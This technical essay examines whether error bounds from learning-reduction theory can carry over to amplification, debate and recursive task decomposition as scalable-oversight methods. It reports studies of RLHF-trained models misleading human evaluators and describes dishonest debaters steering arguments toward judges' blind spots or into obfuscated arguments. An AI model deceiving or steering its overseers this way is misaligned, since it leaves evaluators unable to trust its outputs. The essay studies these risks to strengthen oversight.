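# What learning-reduction theory can guarantee about amplification, debate and recursive task decomposition

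## Overseeing a hard task by splitting it into parts

Amplification, debate and recursive task decomposition are methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge directly. Each method breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones that a person can make, then combines the answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main papers on these methods between 2018 and 2021. The methods address a wider problem called scalable oversight. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this problem as rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems even where people cannot judge it efficiently.

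Machine-learning theorists have studied a similar approach, the learning reduction, for other reasons. It turns a complex prediction problem into simpler ones and combines their solutions, with a proved bound on how error on the simpler problems carries over to the complex one. The oversight methods have much the same structure, so similar bounds might apply to them. Whether they do depends on how each method splits a task and what sort of mistakes the judges make.

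### When people cannot judge the answer

The usual way to train a language model on human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards approval, which is a decent proxy for correctness when raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but when they can't, a wrong answer that looks right gets as much reward as a right one.

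Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between human approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, a model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. After RLHF, human approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs and, in one set-up, from 42.9% to 58.5% on passages, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 points in that set-up and by 18.3 points for programs.

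The models in this experiment were small and the time limits tight, so the effect sizes probably don't transfer to other settings. The mechanism, however, requires only a gap between what is correct and what looks correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect such a gap in much of AI safety research, which involves tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and that people systematically misjudge. They add that training for approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. An error bound that treats a judge's errors as random noise is therefore optimistic.

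### Three ways to build a judgment from smaller ones

Amplification relies on the fact that a person with helpers can answer harder questions than the same person alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write H for the human and X for the model in training. Given a question, H asks a series of subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H puts together a final answer. This combined system is called Amplify^H(X). The next stage, distillation, trains X to produce the slower combined system's answers by itself in a single step. The cycle then repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone. X learns the easy answers, which lets H handle slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. If every round of imitation were perfect, the process would approach what Hubinger (2020), in *An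 overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm took the human's place on five artificial tasks, such as finding distances in a graph. X learned the tasks almost as fast as it did from the true answers. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that these experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

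In debate, two models compete to convince a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which both debaters see a question, state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path down it. That path can be evidence about the whole tree because an opponent chose where to attack. If a strong opponent attacks the weakest spot it can find and still loses, the rest of the argument is presumably sound. This reasoning assumes that lying is harder than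 refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether that is true in a given setting.

In basic amplification the human has to think of the subquestions, whereas in debate the models find them and the human only has to follow their arguments. According to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, one training step in amplification uses a question and the layer of subquestions just below it, while one debate follows a single path to the bottom of the tree of subquestions.

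Recursive task decomposition applies the same idea without a contest. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe a "decompose" operation, which asks for responses to simpler tasks, and a "respond" operation, which uses those responses to do the original task. Splitting continues until a person can do or evaluate the smallest tasks. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels this way. A fixed rule cut the book into chunks, the model summarised each chunk, and then it summarised the summaries until one was left. Labelers could judge each step without having read the book. The final summaries matched human-written ones for about 5% of books, and they often left out important details. Recursive reward modelling is a similar method that splits up the evaluation of a task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger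 and colleagues (2018) propose training a first agent from ordinary user feedback, using it to help the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, and repeating the process with further agents. For example, before training an agent to write research papers, one would train a helper to check whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately.

### Trees, aggregators and the human-judgment oracle

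One notation covers all of these. A task splits into *q* subquestions, each of those splits into *q* more, and the splitting stops after *d* levels at questions that a human can judge. The result is a decomposition tree of width *q* and depth *d*, with *q^d* leaves at the bottom. Take a report which concludes that a drug works, and ask whether that conclusion holds. With *q* = 3 and *d* = 2 the tree might have these nine leaves:

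| Subquestion | Leaf questions |
|---|---|
| Did the team run the trial properly? | Did it fix the outcome measure before seeing the data? Did chance alone decide who got the drug? Does every enrolled patient appear in the results? |
| Do the figures match the data? | Does the patient count agree with the raw file? Does the stated average come out on recalculation? Does the chart plot the same numbers as the table? |
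| Does the conclusion follow from the figures? | Is the difference too large to be luck? Is it large enough to matter to patients? Does the claim stay within the age group in the trial? |

Trees in actual use are larger. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning papers, breaks "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced" into increasingly specific requirements. Its trees for 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper. Each tree took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors, so a good decomposition can itself require a lot of expert work.

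The aggregator is the rule that computes the answer to a question from the answers to its subquestions. The natural rule for the drug report is AND, which means the conclusion holds only if all the answers are yes. *PaperBench* weights each node by its importance. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which grades AI systems on long web searches, combines the two approaches. Failing a critical node blocks credit for its less important siblings, while the other nodes count towards an average. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the aggregator as a program that takes the original input, the *q* subquestions and their yes-or-no answers, and returns a yes or a no. Its standard example is checking a long computation by splitting it in half, then splitting each half again, and so on down to single steps, with AND at every node. A computation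 of 1,024 steps gives a tree of width 2 and depth 10.

A human answers the questions at the leaves of the decomposition. The theory represents this person as a human-judgment oracle, a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, which an algorithm can query but not look inside. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) motivates this with a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, and only human judgment settles what a passage means, but it is too expensive to have an expert read every contract in full for one training label. A debater "queries the oracle" by using what it already knows to predict what a person would say. Only the verifier's queries go to actual raters and take up human time. Complexity theory shows how a weak verifier can check the work of a far more powerful prover, but the main results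 fail once the computation can query an arbitrary black box. The paper recovers efficient checking by making two provers compete.

In the 2026 paper, the oracle is also right by definition, because the correct answer to a leaf question is whatever the oracle returns. Real raters can be wrong, and splitting a task up does not by itself make their small judgments reliable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-relevant items chosen to be hard for AI models. Committees of three were correct on 62.5% of the items, or 64.5% when an AI model first split the task into subtasks. The gain is small, and this kind of comparison does not establish its cause. The study was also a weak test of human leaf judgments. On the only one of the eight datasets for which the study reports this figure, the model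 had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. On questions that the model got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% without its help to 21.8% with it.

### The guarantee one would want

The hoped-for theorem would guarantee that if leaf judgments are wrong at rate ε, the top answer is wrong at rate at most *C* times ε, for some known number *C*. Leike and colleagues asked for something like this in 2018. They called it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, and suggested that if one could bound how the mistakes accumulate, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe.

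A crude version is easy to prove. If everyone combines the subanswers without mistakes, the top answer can be wrong only when at least one leaf is wrong. With nine leaves, each wrong with probability at most 2%, the top answer is wrong with probability at most 9 × 2% = 18%, however the errors are related. So *C* is at most the number of leaves, *q^d*. That bound is tolerable for the drug report, but for a tree with 416 leaves it gives no information once ε reaches about 0.24%, because 416 × 0.24% is about 100%.

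The size of *C* depends heavily on the aggregator. Under AND, a single false "no" is enough to reject a sound report. Under a weighted average, a wrong leaf shifts the final score only by its share of the weight. If each leaf is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected error in a score between 0 and 1 is therefore at most ε, whatever the size of the tree. Most serious questions fall between these cases. The learned parts of a scheme add their own errors. In the amplification experiments, X was always a little less accurate than the combined system it imitated. On questions of a given depth, the combined system was in turn slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X at once.

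**On which questions is ε measured?** An error rate is always a rate over some collection of questions. Here the method generates the questions itself, so ε must be low on the questions in the tree, not just on ordinary ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that X must train on questions broad enough to include every subquestion that will come up. Wu and colleagues met the problem in practice. Above the lowest level, their model was summarising its own earlier summaries, so each round of training changed the inputs it would face next. They did not measure how much harm this did. The same problem appears in the literature on reductions. *Boosting*, which builds an accurate predictor out of weak ones, needs each weak predictor to beat chance on data that the procedure has reweighted, and *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) warns that the reweighted data may be hard.

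For the novels, a fixed rule chose the questions. In amplification, a person or a model trained to imitate one chooses them. In debate, a player who wants to win chooses them, and a player who knows where human judges go wrong has every reason to steer the argument there. A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into an obfuscated argument, which both sides know contains a flaw that neither can feasibly locate. So an average over questions that nobody chose with intent is weak evidence about amplification or debate. AISI's agenda therefore includes the questions of how large the errors left by these methods are and whether an adversary could exploit them.

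## Learning reductions and the bounds they prove

Bounds of the form "*C* times ε" already exist for ordinary prediction problems. Machine-learning theorists proved most of them in the 2000s, for tasks such as choosing one of *k* labels using yes-or-no questions. The known values of *C* range from a small constant to about *k*, depending on the questions and the rule for combining the answers.

### Two maps and an inequality

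*Alternative Machine Learning Reductions Definitions*, an undated post on the blog of John Langford, who co-wrote much of this theory, sets a reduction out as two maps. The first, *R*, turns examples of the hard problem into examples of an easier one. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a base predictor *b* on the easier examples. The second map, *Q*, turns *b* into a predictor for the hard problem. The theorem to prove is that for every base predictor *b* and every distribution *D* over hard examples,

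loss of *Q*(*b*) on *D* ≤ *f*(loss of *b* on *R*(*D*)).

Here *R*(*D*) is the induced distribution. Sampling from it means drawing an example from *D*, applying *R* and, if this produces several easier examples, picking one of them at random. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005), in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, require that *f* never decrease and that *f*(0) = 0, so if the base predictors make no errors, the combined predictor must make none either. Their definition applies *f* to the largest error among the base predictors. Many later theorems use the average instead, which gives a stronger result because the average can't exceed the maximum. One model can solve all the base problems if its input includes the name of the problem.

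Learning theorists use reductions to turn a good solution to an easy problem into a good solution to a hard one, whereas complexity theorists use them mostly to show that a problem is hard. The result is always relative, because it gives the error on the hard problem if the error on the easy one is ε, but does not show whether any algorithm can reach ε.

### One-against-all, mistake by mistake

The standard example is one-against-all. For photographs of handwritten digits, *k* = 10. *R* turns each labelled photo into ten yes-or-no examples ("is it a 0?", "is it a 1?" and so on), and the correct answer is yes for exactly one of them. To classify a new photo, *Q* collects the ten predicted answers and picks the digit with a yes. If several digits have a yes, it picks one of them at random, and if none does, it picks any of the ten at random.

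Suppose the base predictors are wrong on average at rate ε. *Reductions from Supervised Learning to Classification*, an undated draft on Langford's site, bounds the error of the whole by pricing each way of going wrong in base mistakes:

- A single false negative leaves no yes at all. The random guess is then wrong with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, at the price of one mistake.
- With *n* false positives beside the true yes, the pick is wrong with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That comes to 1/(*n* + 1) per mistake, or at most 1/2.
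- A false negative together with *n* false positives makes the answer wrong for certain, at the price of *n* + 1 mistakes, which is again at most 1/2 per mistake.

A lone false negative adds the most error per base mistake, so each mistake adds at most (*k* − 1)/*k* to the chance of a wrong label. Each photo involves *k* base questions, which produce *k*ε mistakes on average, so the chance of a wrong label is at most (*k* − 1)ε. For ten digits and a base error rate of 1%, the bound is 9%.

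If *Q* always chose the same digit instead of guessing at random when no predictor returned yes, one false negative could make the answer certain to be wrong, and the factor would be *k*.

False negatives do more damage than false positives, so a further improvement is to penalize them more heavily in training, which makes the base predictors more likely to answer yes. The draft sets the penalties at *k* − 1 for a false negative and *k*/2 for a false positive. With these penalties, either kind of mistake adds at most 1/*k* to the probability of a wrong label per unit of penalty. The average penalty at stake per base question is (*k* + 2)(*k* − 1)/(2*k*), and this becomes the new factor in the bound. For ten digits it is 5.4 instead of 9, and for large *k* it is about *k*/2. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* reports that random tie-breaking and weighting both help in practice too. However,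 the bound makes the change look a little better than it is, because ε is now a weighted error rate in which false negatives count for more.

### Questions with redundancy

One-against-all is fragile because identifying each label depends on a positive prediction from a single classifier. The tree reduction makes fewer binary predictions per example. It splits the labels into two halves, predicts which half contains the right one, and repeats this on that half until one label remains. The result is wrong only if some predictor on the path errs, so base predictors with error ε give a multiclass error of at most ε log₂ *k*.

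Error-correcting output codes can remove the dependence on *k*. Each label gets a string of *n* bits, chosen so that the strings of any two labels differ in at least *d* places. A separate base predictor learns each bit, which is whether the label belongs to a certain set, and *Q* picks the label whose string is closest to the predicted bits. A wrong label can be closest only if at least *d*/2 of the *n* bits are wrong. Each multiclass error therefore requires at least a fraction *d*/(2*n*) of the base predictions to be wrong, so the multiclass error rate is at most 2*n*ε/*d*. In a Hadamard code any two strings differ in exactly half their places, so the bound is 4ε for any number of labels. One-against-all is the special case in which each string has a single 1. Two such strings differ in only two places, and *n* = *k*, so the bound is *k*ε.

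In cost-sensitive classification, each choice has its own cost, like the travel times of different routes to work, so some wrong answers are worse than others. Any problem with finitely many choices and bounded losses fits this form. The main result in the 2005 paper on error-limiting reductions is a method for such problems called weighted all-pairs. A base predictor predicts which choice in each pair has the lower cost, and the method outputs the choice that wins the most comparisons. Each comparison has a weight that grows with the difference in cost. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, when the lowest cost is zero, a choice of cost *c* can win only if the base predictor makes mistakes with total weight at least *c*/2. The weights for one example add up to the sum of its costs, so the expected cost is at most 2ε times the expected sum of costs.

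That generality loosens the bound. When every wrong label has cost 1, the costs sum to *k* − 1 and the bound is 2(*k* − 1)ε, which is worse than the bound for plain one-against-all. In experiments on seven datasets with artificial costs, the version that the proof covers did well on some problems and badly on others, while a variant with a separate predictor for each pair was more consistent.

Pairwise reductions are still in use. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) reduces classification among *K* labels with linear predictors to a binary problem for each pair of labels. The error bound has a term *K*²ε and a second term in which *K* multiplies the lowest error that any linear classifier could achieve on the whole problem. This second term stays large on noisy data no matter how well the binary learner performs.

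### When the labels are noisy

Noise is a problem for error reductions in general. In one-against-all, a base predictor that always answers no is wrong on exactly one of the *k* questions. Its average error is 1/*k*, so the bound is (*k* − 1)/*k*, the error rate of a random guess. If no label has a probability above one half, no base predictor can do better. With ten labels, the likeliest at 49%, the best possible classifier is wrong 51% of the time, but the theorem only guarantees an error of at most 90%. Langford complains in *The State of the Reduction* that when the subproblems are inherently hard, a guarantee that assumes good performance on them is vacuous.

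*Learning Reductions that Really Work* gives a three-class example showing that the bound is not merely pessimistic, because optimal base predictors can still combine into a bad classifier. Let the classes have probabilities 1/2 − 2δ, 1/4 + δ and 1/4 + δ, with δ small and positive. With δ = 0.01 these are 48%, 26% and 26%, which could be the chances that each of three parts caused a machine to fail. Each base predictor says whether one particular part was the cause, and its best answer is no because every probability is below one half. *Q* then gets no yes answers, so it picks a part at random and is wrong two times in three. Naming the first part every time would be wrong only 52% of the time. The excess error is 2/3 − (1/2 + 2δ) = 1/6 − 2δ, which is positive for every δ below 1/12 and is 14.7 percentage points when δ = 0.01.

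The error arises in the combination step, because a no doesn't distinguish 48% from 26%, and more training on yes-or-no answers can't recover the difference. A reduction is called consistent if optimal base predictors always yield an optimal overall predictor, so one-against-all with yes-or-no answers is inconsistent. The tree reduction does worse on the same numbers. If it groups the two 26% parts together, their combined 52% exceeds the 48%, so it chooses the wrong branch and its final answer is wrong 74% of the time. In *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, Langford and Beygelzimer prove that ordinary output codes are also inconsistent, and that for any choice of code the error rate can exceed the optimum by nearly 1/6.

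### From error to regret

The remedy is to use regret, which is a predictor's loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on the same problem. A regret reduction has the same form as an error reduction, with regret in place of loss. For every *b* and every *D*, the regret of *Q*(*b*) on *D* is at most *f* applied to the regret of *b* on *R*(*D*). The reduction is called consistent if *f*(0) = 0.

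One-against-all becomes consistent if the base predictors estimate probabilities instead of answering yes or no, training penalises the squared error of the estimates, and *Q* picks the label with the highest estimate. In the machine example, *Q* picks the first part when given accurate estimates of 48%, 26% and 26%.

The bound for this version takes a few lines to derive. Fix an input. Let *p*ₐ be the true probability of label *a* and *f*ₐ the estimate. The expected squared loss of the estimate exceeds that of the true probability by exactly (*p*ₐ − *f*ₐ)², so that is the regret on label *a*. Let *a*\* be the likeliest label. For *Q* to pick a wrong label *a* instead, the estimates must satisfy *f*ₐ ≥ *f*ₐ\*. The cheapest way to bring this about is to move both estimates to the midpoint between *p*ₐ and *p*ₐ\*, and leave all the others correct. Each of the two moves covers a distance of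 (*p*ₐ\* − *p*ₐ)/2. Together they cost (*p*ₐ\* − *p*ₐ)²/2 in squared error, and the average over all *k* labels is

*r* = (*p*ₐ\* − *p*ₐ)² / 2*k*.

The overall regret is the probability lost by picking *a*, *p*ₐ\* − *p*ₐ. Solving for it gives at most √(2*kr*). Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality because the square root is concave. The bound is tight because a base predictor can make exactly these errors.

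Because of the square root, the bound is much larger than *r* when *r* is small. With ten labels and an average squared regret of 0.001, the multiclass regret can be as high as 0.14, and halving this bound requires cutting *r* to a quarter of its value. Even so, switching to regression usually helps. In a comparison on handwritten digits in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, the regression version had consistently lower multiclass error than the yes-or-no version.

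The square root comes partly from the choice of base loss. In *One-against-all*, Hsu measures the expected size of the largest estimation error among the *k* labels and proves that the excess multiclass error is at most twice that, with no square root or *k* in the bound. The proof uses only the fact that the wrong label's estimate can be too high, and the right label's too low, by at most the largest error. The root and the *k* both reappear if the largest error has to be inferred from the average squared error.

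Reductions can be stacked, and the growth rate of *f* matters more when they are. If one reduction turns a loss of *e* into *g*(*e*) and another turns *e* into *h*(*e*), the two in sequence give *g*(*h*(*e*)). A factor of 4 applied at each of five levels becomes a factor of 1,024. Ignoring constants, a square root applied three times turns a regret of one in a hundred million into one in ten.

### Tournaments

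Langford and Beygelzimer removed *k* from the bound by using a code whose base problems concern the probability that the label lies in a given set. Their bound is 4√*r*, where *r* is now the average binary regret, so an average binary regret of 0.01 still allows a multiclass regret of 0.4. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) removed the square root as well.

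They start with a single-elimination tournament, the filter tree, in which labels meet in pairs and a base predictor picks the more likely one. The winners advance until one label remains. In the machine example, one of the 26% parts beats the other and then loses to the 48% part, so the tournament picks the correct part. The ordinary tree went wrong because it compared the 48% part with the other two combined. Training proceeds one round at a time because the predictors from earlier rounds determine which labels meet in later ones. The regret of the whole tree is at most its depth times the average binary regret *r*, or *r* log₂ *k*.

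Running several independent copies of the tournament does not improve this, because someone who controls the base predictors can corrupt every copy at the same average rate. Repeating only the comparisons near the end does help, because a single corrupt result does the most damage there. An error-correcting tournament therefore runs several interleaved eliminations and then plays off their winners, with more weight on the matches closer to the final. With about 4 ln *k* eliminations, the overall regret is at most 5.5*r* for any realistic number of labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that no deterministic reduction from more than two labels to binary classification can guarantee a factor below 2, and that the limit is close to 3 if the number of rounds is fixed in advance.

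For 64 labels and a base error or regret of 1%, the bounds are as follows.

| Reduction | Base question | Bound | With *k* = 64 and a base value of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-all | Is it this label? | (*k* − 1)ε | 63% |
| Weighted one-against-all | Is it this label? | (*k* + 2)(*k* − 1)ε / 2*k* | 32% |
| Tree | Which half contains the label? | ε log₂ *k* | 6% |
| Output codes | Is the label in this set? | 4ε | 4% |
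| One-against-all by regression | How likely is this label? | √(2*kr*) | above 100% |
| Codes with probabilities | Is this set's probability above a threshold? | 4√*r* | 40% |
| Filter tree | Which of these two is likelier? | *r* log₂ *k* | 6% |
| Error-correcting tournament | Which of these two is likelier? | 5.5*r* | 5.5% |

The last column should not be read as a ranking, because a small *C* helps only if the base questions are still easy enough to answer well. With 64 labels, a predictor that always answers no to "is it this label?" is right 98.4% of the time, so a base error of 1% is little improvement. For "is the label in this set?", where the set holds half the labels, the same predictor is wrong about half the time, and an error of 1% may be unattainable. Langford and Beygelzimer concede that telling a random set of labels apart from the rest may be much harder than recognising a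 single label.

### Errors that an adversary places

All of these theorems hold for every base predictor with the stated average error or regret, including one whose mistakes an adversary has arranged to do the most harm. The proofs mostly work by calculating how much error or regret the adversary would need for each way of causing harm, as in the three cases of one-against-all and the midpoint argument for regression. Langford and Beygelzimer describe their proof as finding the most efficient strategy for an adversary with a fixed amount of regret to allocate. According to the tournament paper, its construction withstands biased referees and some forms of bribery and collusion, among other things.

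This guarantee is much stronger than one that assumes independent errors. In the output code for 64 labels with 64 base predictors, at least 16 predictors must be wrong at the same time before the combined prediction can be wrong. If each were wrong independently 1% of the time, the chance of 16 or more being wrong together would be a few in 10¹⁸. The theorem's bound is 4%, because it allows for the mistakes all falling on the same inputs. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues considered the calculation with independent errors and found it hard to justify in practice, since noisy labels alone make errors highly dependent.

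A bound of this kind therefore holds even if an opponent concentrates the errors where they do the most harm, as long as the average stays at ε. But an opponent can still raise the average, as a debater does by steering towards questions the judge tends to get wrong. If a base predictor receives only inputs on which it fails, ε is close to 100%, and the theorem is still true but useless.

### What the theorems assume

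The theorems do not require independent examples, a particular learning algorithm or honest mistakes. They do require three other things.

1. The transform is fixed and correct. *R* and *Q* are explicit procedures that run without error, and correct base answers must determine the correct whole. In one-against-all this is true by construction, since exactly one of the *k* questions has the answer yes. In the drug report with its nine leaf questions it is an extra assumption. None of the nine covers whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, so nine correct answers of yes could still support a false conclusion. An error bound doesn't help with a flaw of this sort, because every base error is zero.

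2. The loss has a definition. Each example comes with a correct label, or with a cost for every choice, and the error of the whole is an average of these. The label has a second job as well, because *R* computes the answers to the base questions from it: a photo labelled 7 yields one yes and nine noes. Oversight runs in the opposite direction. People supply answers to the small questions because nobody has the answer to the large one.

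3. ε describes the induced distribution. It is the error on the questions that *R* produces from the inputs that actually arrive, in the proportions in which it produces them and with whatever weights the theorem uses. When later questions depend on earlier predictors, the distribution depends on those predictors too.

Every theorem assumes low base error, which has to be established separately. The draft on Langford's site gives the example of code-breaking. One can phrase the recovery of a message from its encrypted form as a set of prediction problems, apply a reduction and obtain a valid bound. This won't break a good cipher, because no learning algorithm gets the base error down.

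A reduction can turn an easy task into hard ones. In an example from *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, three classes lie along a line at the values 1, 2 and 3, and each base predictor can make only one cut. Separating class 2 from the other two takes two cuts, so one-against-all does badly, but comparing the classes in pairs works well. In *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024) give a more general result about reductions from classification to convex optimisation, a family of problems with efficient standard algorithms. They prove that the new problem sometimes needs exponentially more parameters than the usual measure of the original problem's complexity would suggest.

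The difficulty remains with regret, because regret compares the model with the best of all conceivable predictors. A model that can only draw one cut has high regret on class 2 even after perfect training. Langford's post on definitions proposes comparing the model with the best member of its own class instead, and notes that little was known about such reductions beyond one simple case. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops bounds relative to a restricted class for a related problem, in which training minimises a convenient substitute for the error rate. Its baseline at each input is the most likely of the labels that models in the class can output. A bound of that kind can show that training found nearly the best model available, but even the best one may answer many of the base questions wrongly.

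## How much a wrong part can change the whole answer

Each reduction above has its own questions and its own rule for combining the answers, so theorists could work out its constant once. A decomposition tree can use any aggregator at any node, so bounding the error of the top answer requires knowing how easily each aggregator turns wrong subanswers into a wrong answer.

### When every part has to be right

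The crude bound of *q^d* times the leaf error follows from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. When a claim is true and the aggregator is AND, a single wrong subanswer makes the combined answer wrong, so each level can multiply the error by *q*.

A tree of width 3 and depth 10 has 59,049 leaves. If people judge each leaf wrongly once in a thousand times, the bound on the top error is 59, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a top error of at most 5%, the leaf error would have to be below one in a million. A cleverer proof would not give a better bound, because if every task has exactly one wrong leaf, in a random place, then each leaf is wrong only once in 59,049 times and the top answer is wrong every time.

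*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which studies language models that call themselves to solve subtasks, warns that errors can accumulate as the recursion gets deeper. It also describes an advantage over one long chain of reasoning: the model discards its working on a subtask once it has an answer, so mistakes in the working can't mislead the rest of the computation. This helps only partly under AND, because a wrong answer returned from one subtask can still make the whole answer wrong.

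The same fragility means that checking an answer takes a lot of work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an earlier impossibility result based on the idea that if a computation's output depends on every answer from an oracle, a verifier has to check every answer. The verifier then saves no work compared with doing the whole computation.

### Stability

Other aggregators tolerate some mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this tolerance with a number ρ. An aggregator is ρ-stable at a node if, for every ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε.

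The definition limits only each subanswer's marginal error probability, which is how often it is wrong regardless of the others. Errors can occur together in any pattern within those limits, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst one, as in the reduction theorems.

An earlier version of the work used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones, which caused an error in the main theorem that Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed. In that version, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described a stable argument as one where someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with perhaps 95%. Under the marginal definition, no argument has this property. The subanswers may all be wrong on the same 10% of occasions, and if reversing them all reverses the main answer, that answer is also wrong 10% of the time. More generally, ρ is at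 least 1 for any aggregator whose output the subanswers can change. Without a further assumption about how mistakes are related, errors never shrink on the way up the tree, and at best they grow slowly.

### Computing ρ

ρ is the answer to a small optimisation problem, so we don't have to check the definition against every joint distribution of mistakes. Computer scientists had already studied this problem in query complexity, the theory of how many bits of its input an algorithm has to read.

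Call a set *B* of subquestions a sensitive block if reversing the correct answers in *B*, and no others, changes the combined answer. An adversary who wants a wrong answer at the top has to corrupt a sensitive block. Let the adversary corrupt exactly the block *B* with probability ε × *w*(*B*). The best attack then solves this problem:

maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks, where every *w*(*B*) is at least 0 and, for each subquestion, the *w*(*B*) of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

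The last condition keeps the error on each subanswer at or below ε. The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at *z*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an aggregator is ρ-stable at a node exactly when this maximum is at most ρ, so the smallest valid ρ equals the maximum.

The problem is a linear program, because both the goal and the limits are sums. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight *t*ᵢ on each subquestion *i*:

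minimise the sum of the *t*ᵢ, where every *t*ᵢ is at least 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Any set of weights that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on ρ, and any attack gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, ρ is exactly that value.

For AND with all *q* answers yes, each subquestion is a sensitive block on its own. An attack with *w* = 1 on each of these blocks totals *q*. Weights of 1 on every subquestion also total *q*, so ρ = *q*, the same factor as in the union bound.

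Suppose a majority vote is taken over 60 studies of a drug, 40 of which really do support it. To remove the majority, at least 10 of the 40 must be reversed, and reversing any of the other 20 only makes this harder. Weights of 1/10 on each of the 40 and 0 on the rest therefore cover every sensitive block, and they add up to 4. The matching attack reverses 10 of the 40 at random. Each of the 40 then has a one-in-four chance of being reversed, so an attack that happens with probability 4ε makes each of them wrong with probability ε. Hence ρ = 4. Any even number of studies with two thirds in favour gives the same value. With an odd number, ρ is below 4 (six studies out of nine give 3, for example) but approaches 4 as the number of studies grows.

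If *a* subanswers are on the winning side and *m* of them must change to alter the result, ρ = *a*/*m*. With 31 of 60 studies in favour, one change is enough, so ρ is 31. ρ depends on the margin as a share of the vote. Doubling both numbers, to 62 of 120, leaves ρ at 31, but with 61 of 120 in favour it rises to 61.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose a report on a drug is sound if its raw data are genuine and at least two of three re-analyses confirm the result, and suppose the correct answer to all four questions is yes. One wrong answer about the data is enough to reject the report, so that question needs a weight of 1. Rejecting it through the re-analyses takes two wrong answers, so each of those questions needs a weight of only 1/2. The total is 2.5. Equal weights would have to be 1 on all four questions, for a total of 4.

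Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, note that ρ is at least the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks, and at most the size of the smallest set of correct subanswers that settles the result alone. For three unanimous votes, the lower bound is 1, since any two votes form a sensitive block and only one vote remains. The upper bound is 2, since two votes make a majority. The formula *a*/*m* gives 3/2, which lies between them. For the 60 studies, the upper bound is 31, far above the true value of 4.

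Some constants in the theory of reductions come from the same calculation. In the output code with 64 base predictors, a wrong label needs at least 16 wrong bits, so a weight of 1/16 on each bit covers every set of errors that could produce one, and the weights total 4. Chen and colleagues similarly require that the output of their proof systems stay the same if at most a fraction δ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this condition amounts to the dual program with equal weights, which gives ρ of at most about 1/δ.

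The programs also extend to aggregators that return a score. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a paper in quantum complexity theory, defines fractional block sensitivity for functions with values between 0 and 1. The only change is that the weights in a block must add up to at least the amount by which changing that block changes the output. The weights of a weighted average satisfy this constraint and sum to 1, so ρ = 1. This is why the expected error of a weighted score doesn't grow with the size of the tree.

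### From one node to the whole tree

Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. use ρ to design and analyse debate protocols. The bound below follows from the dual program in a few lines, though neither group states it as a learning reduction.

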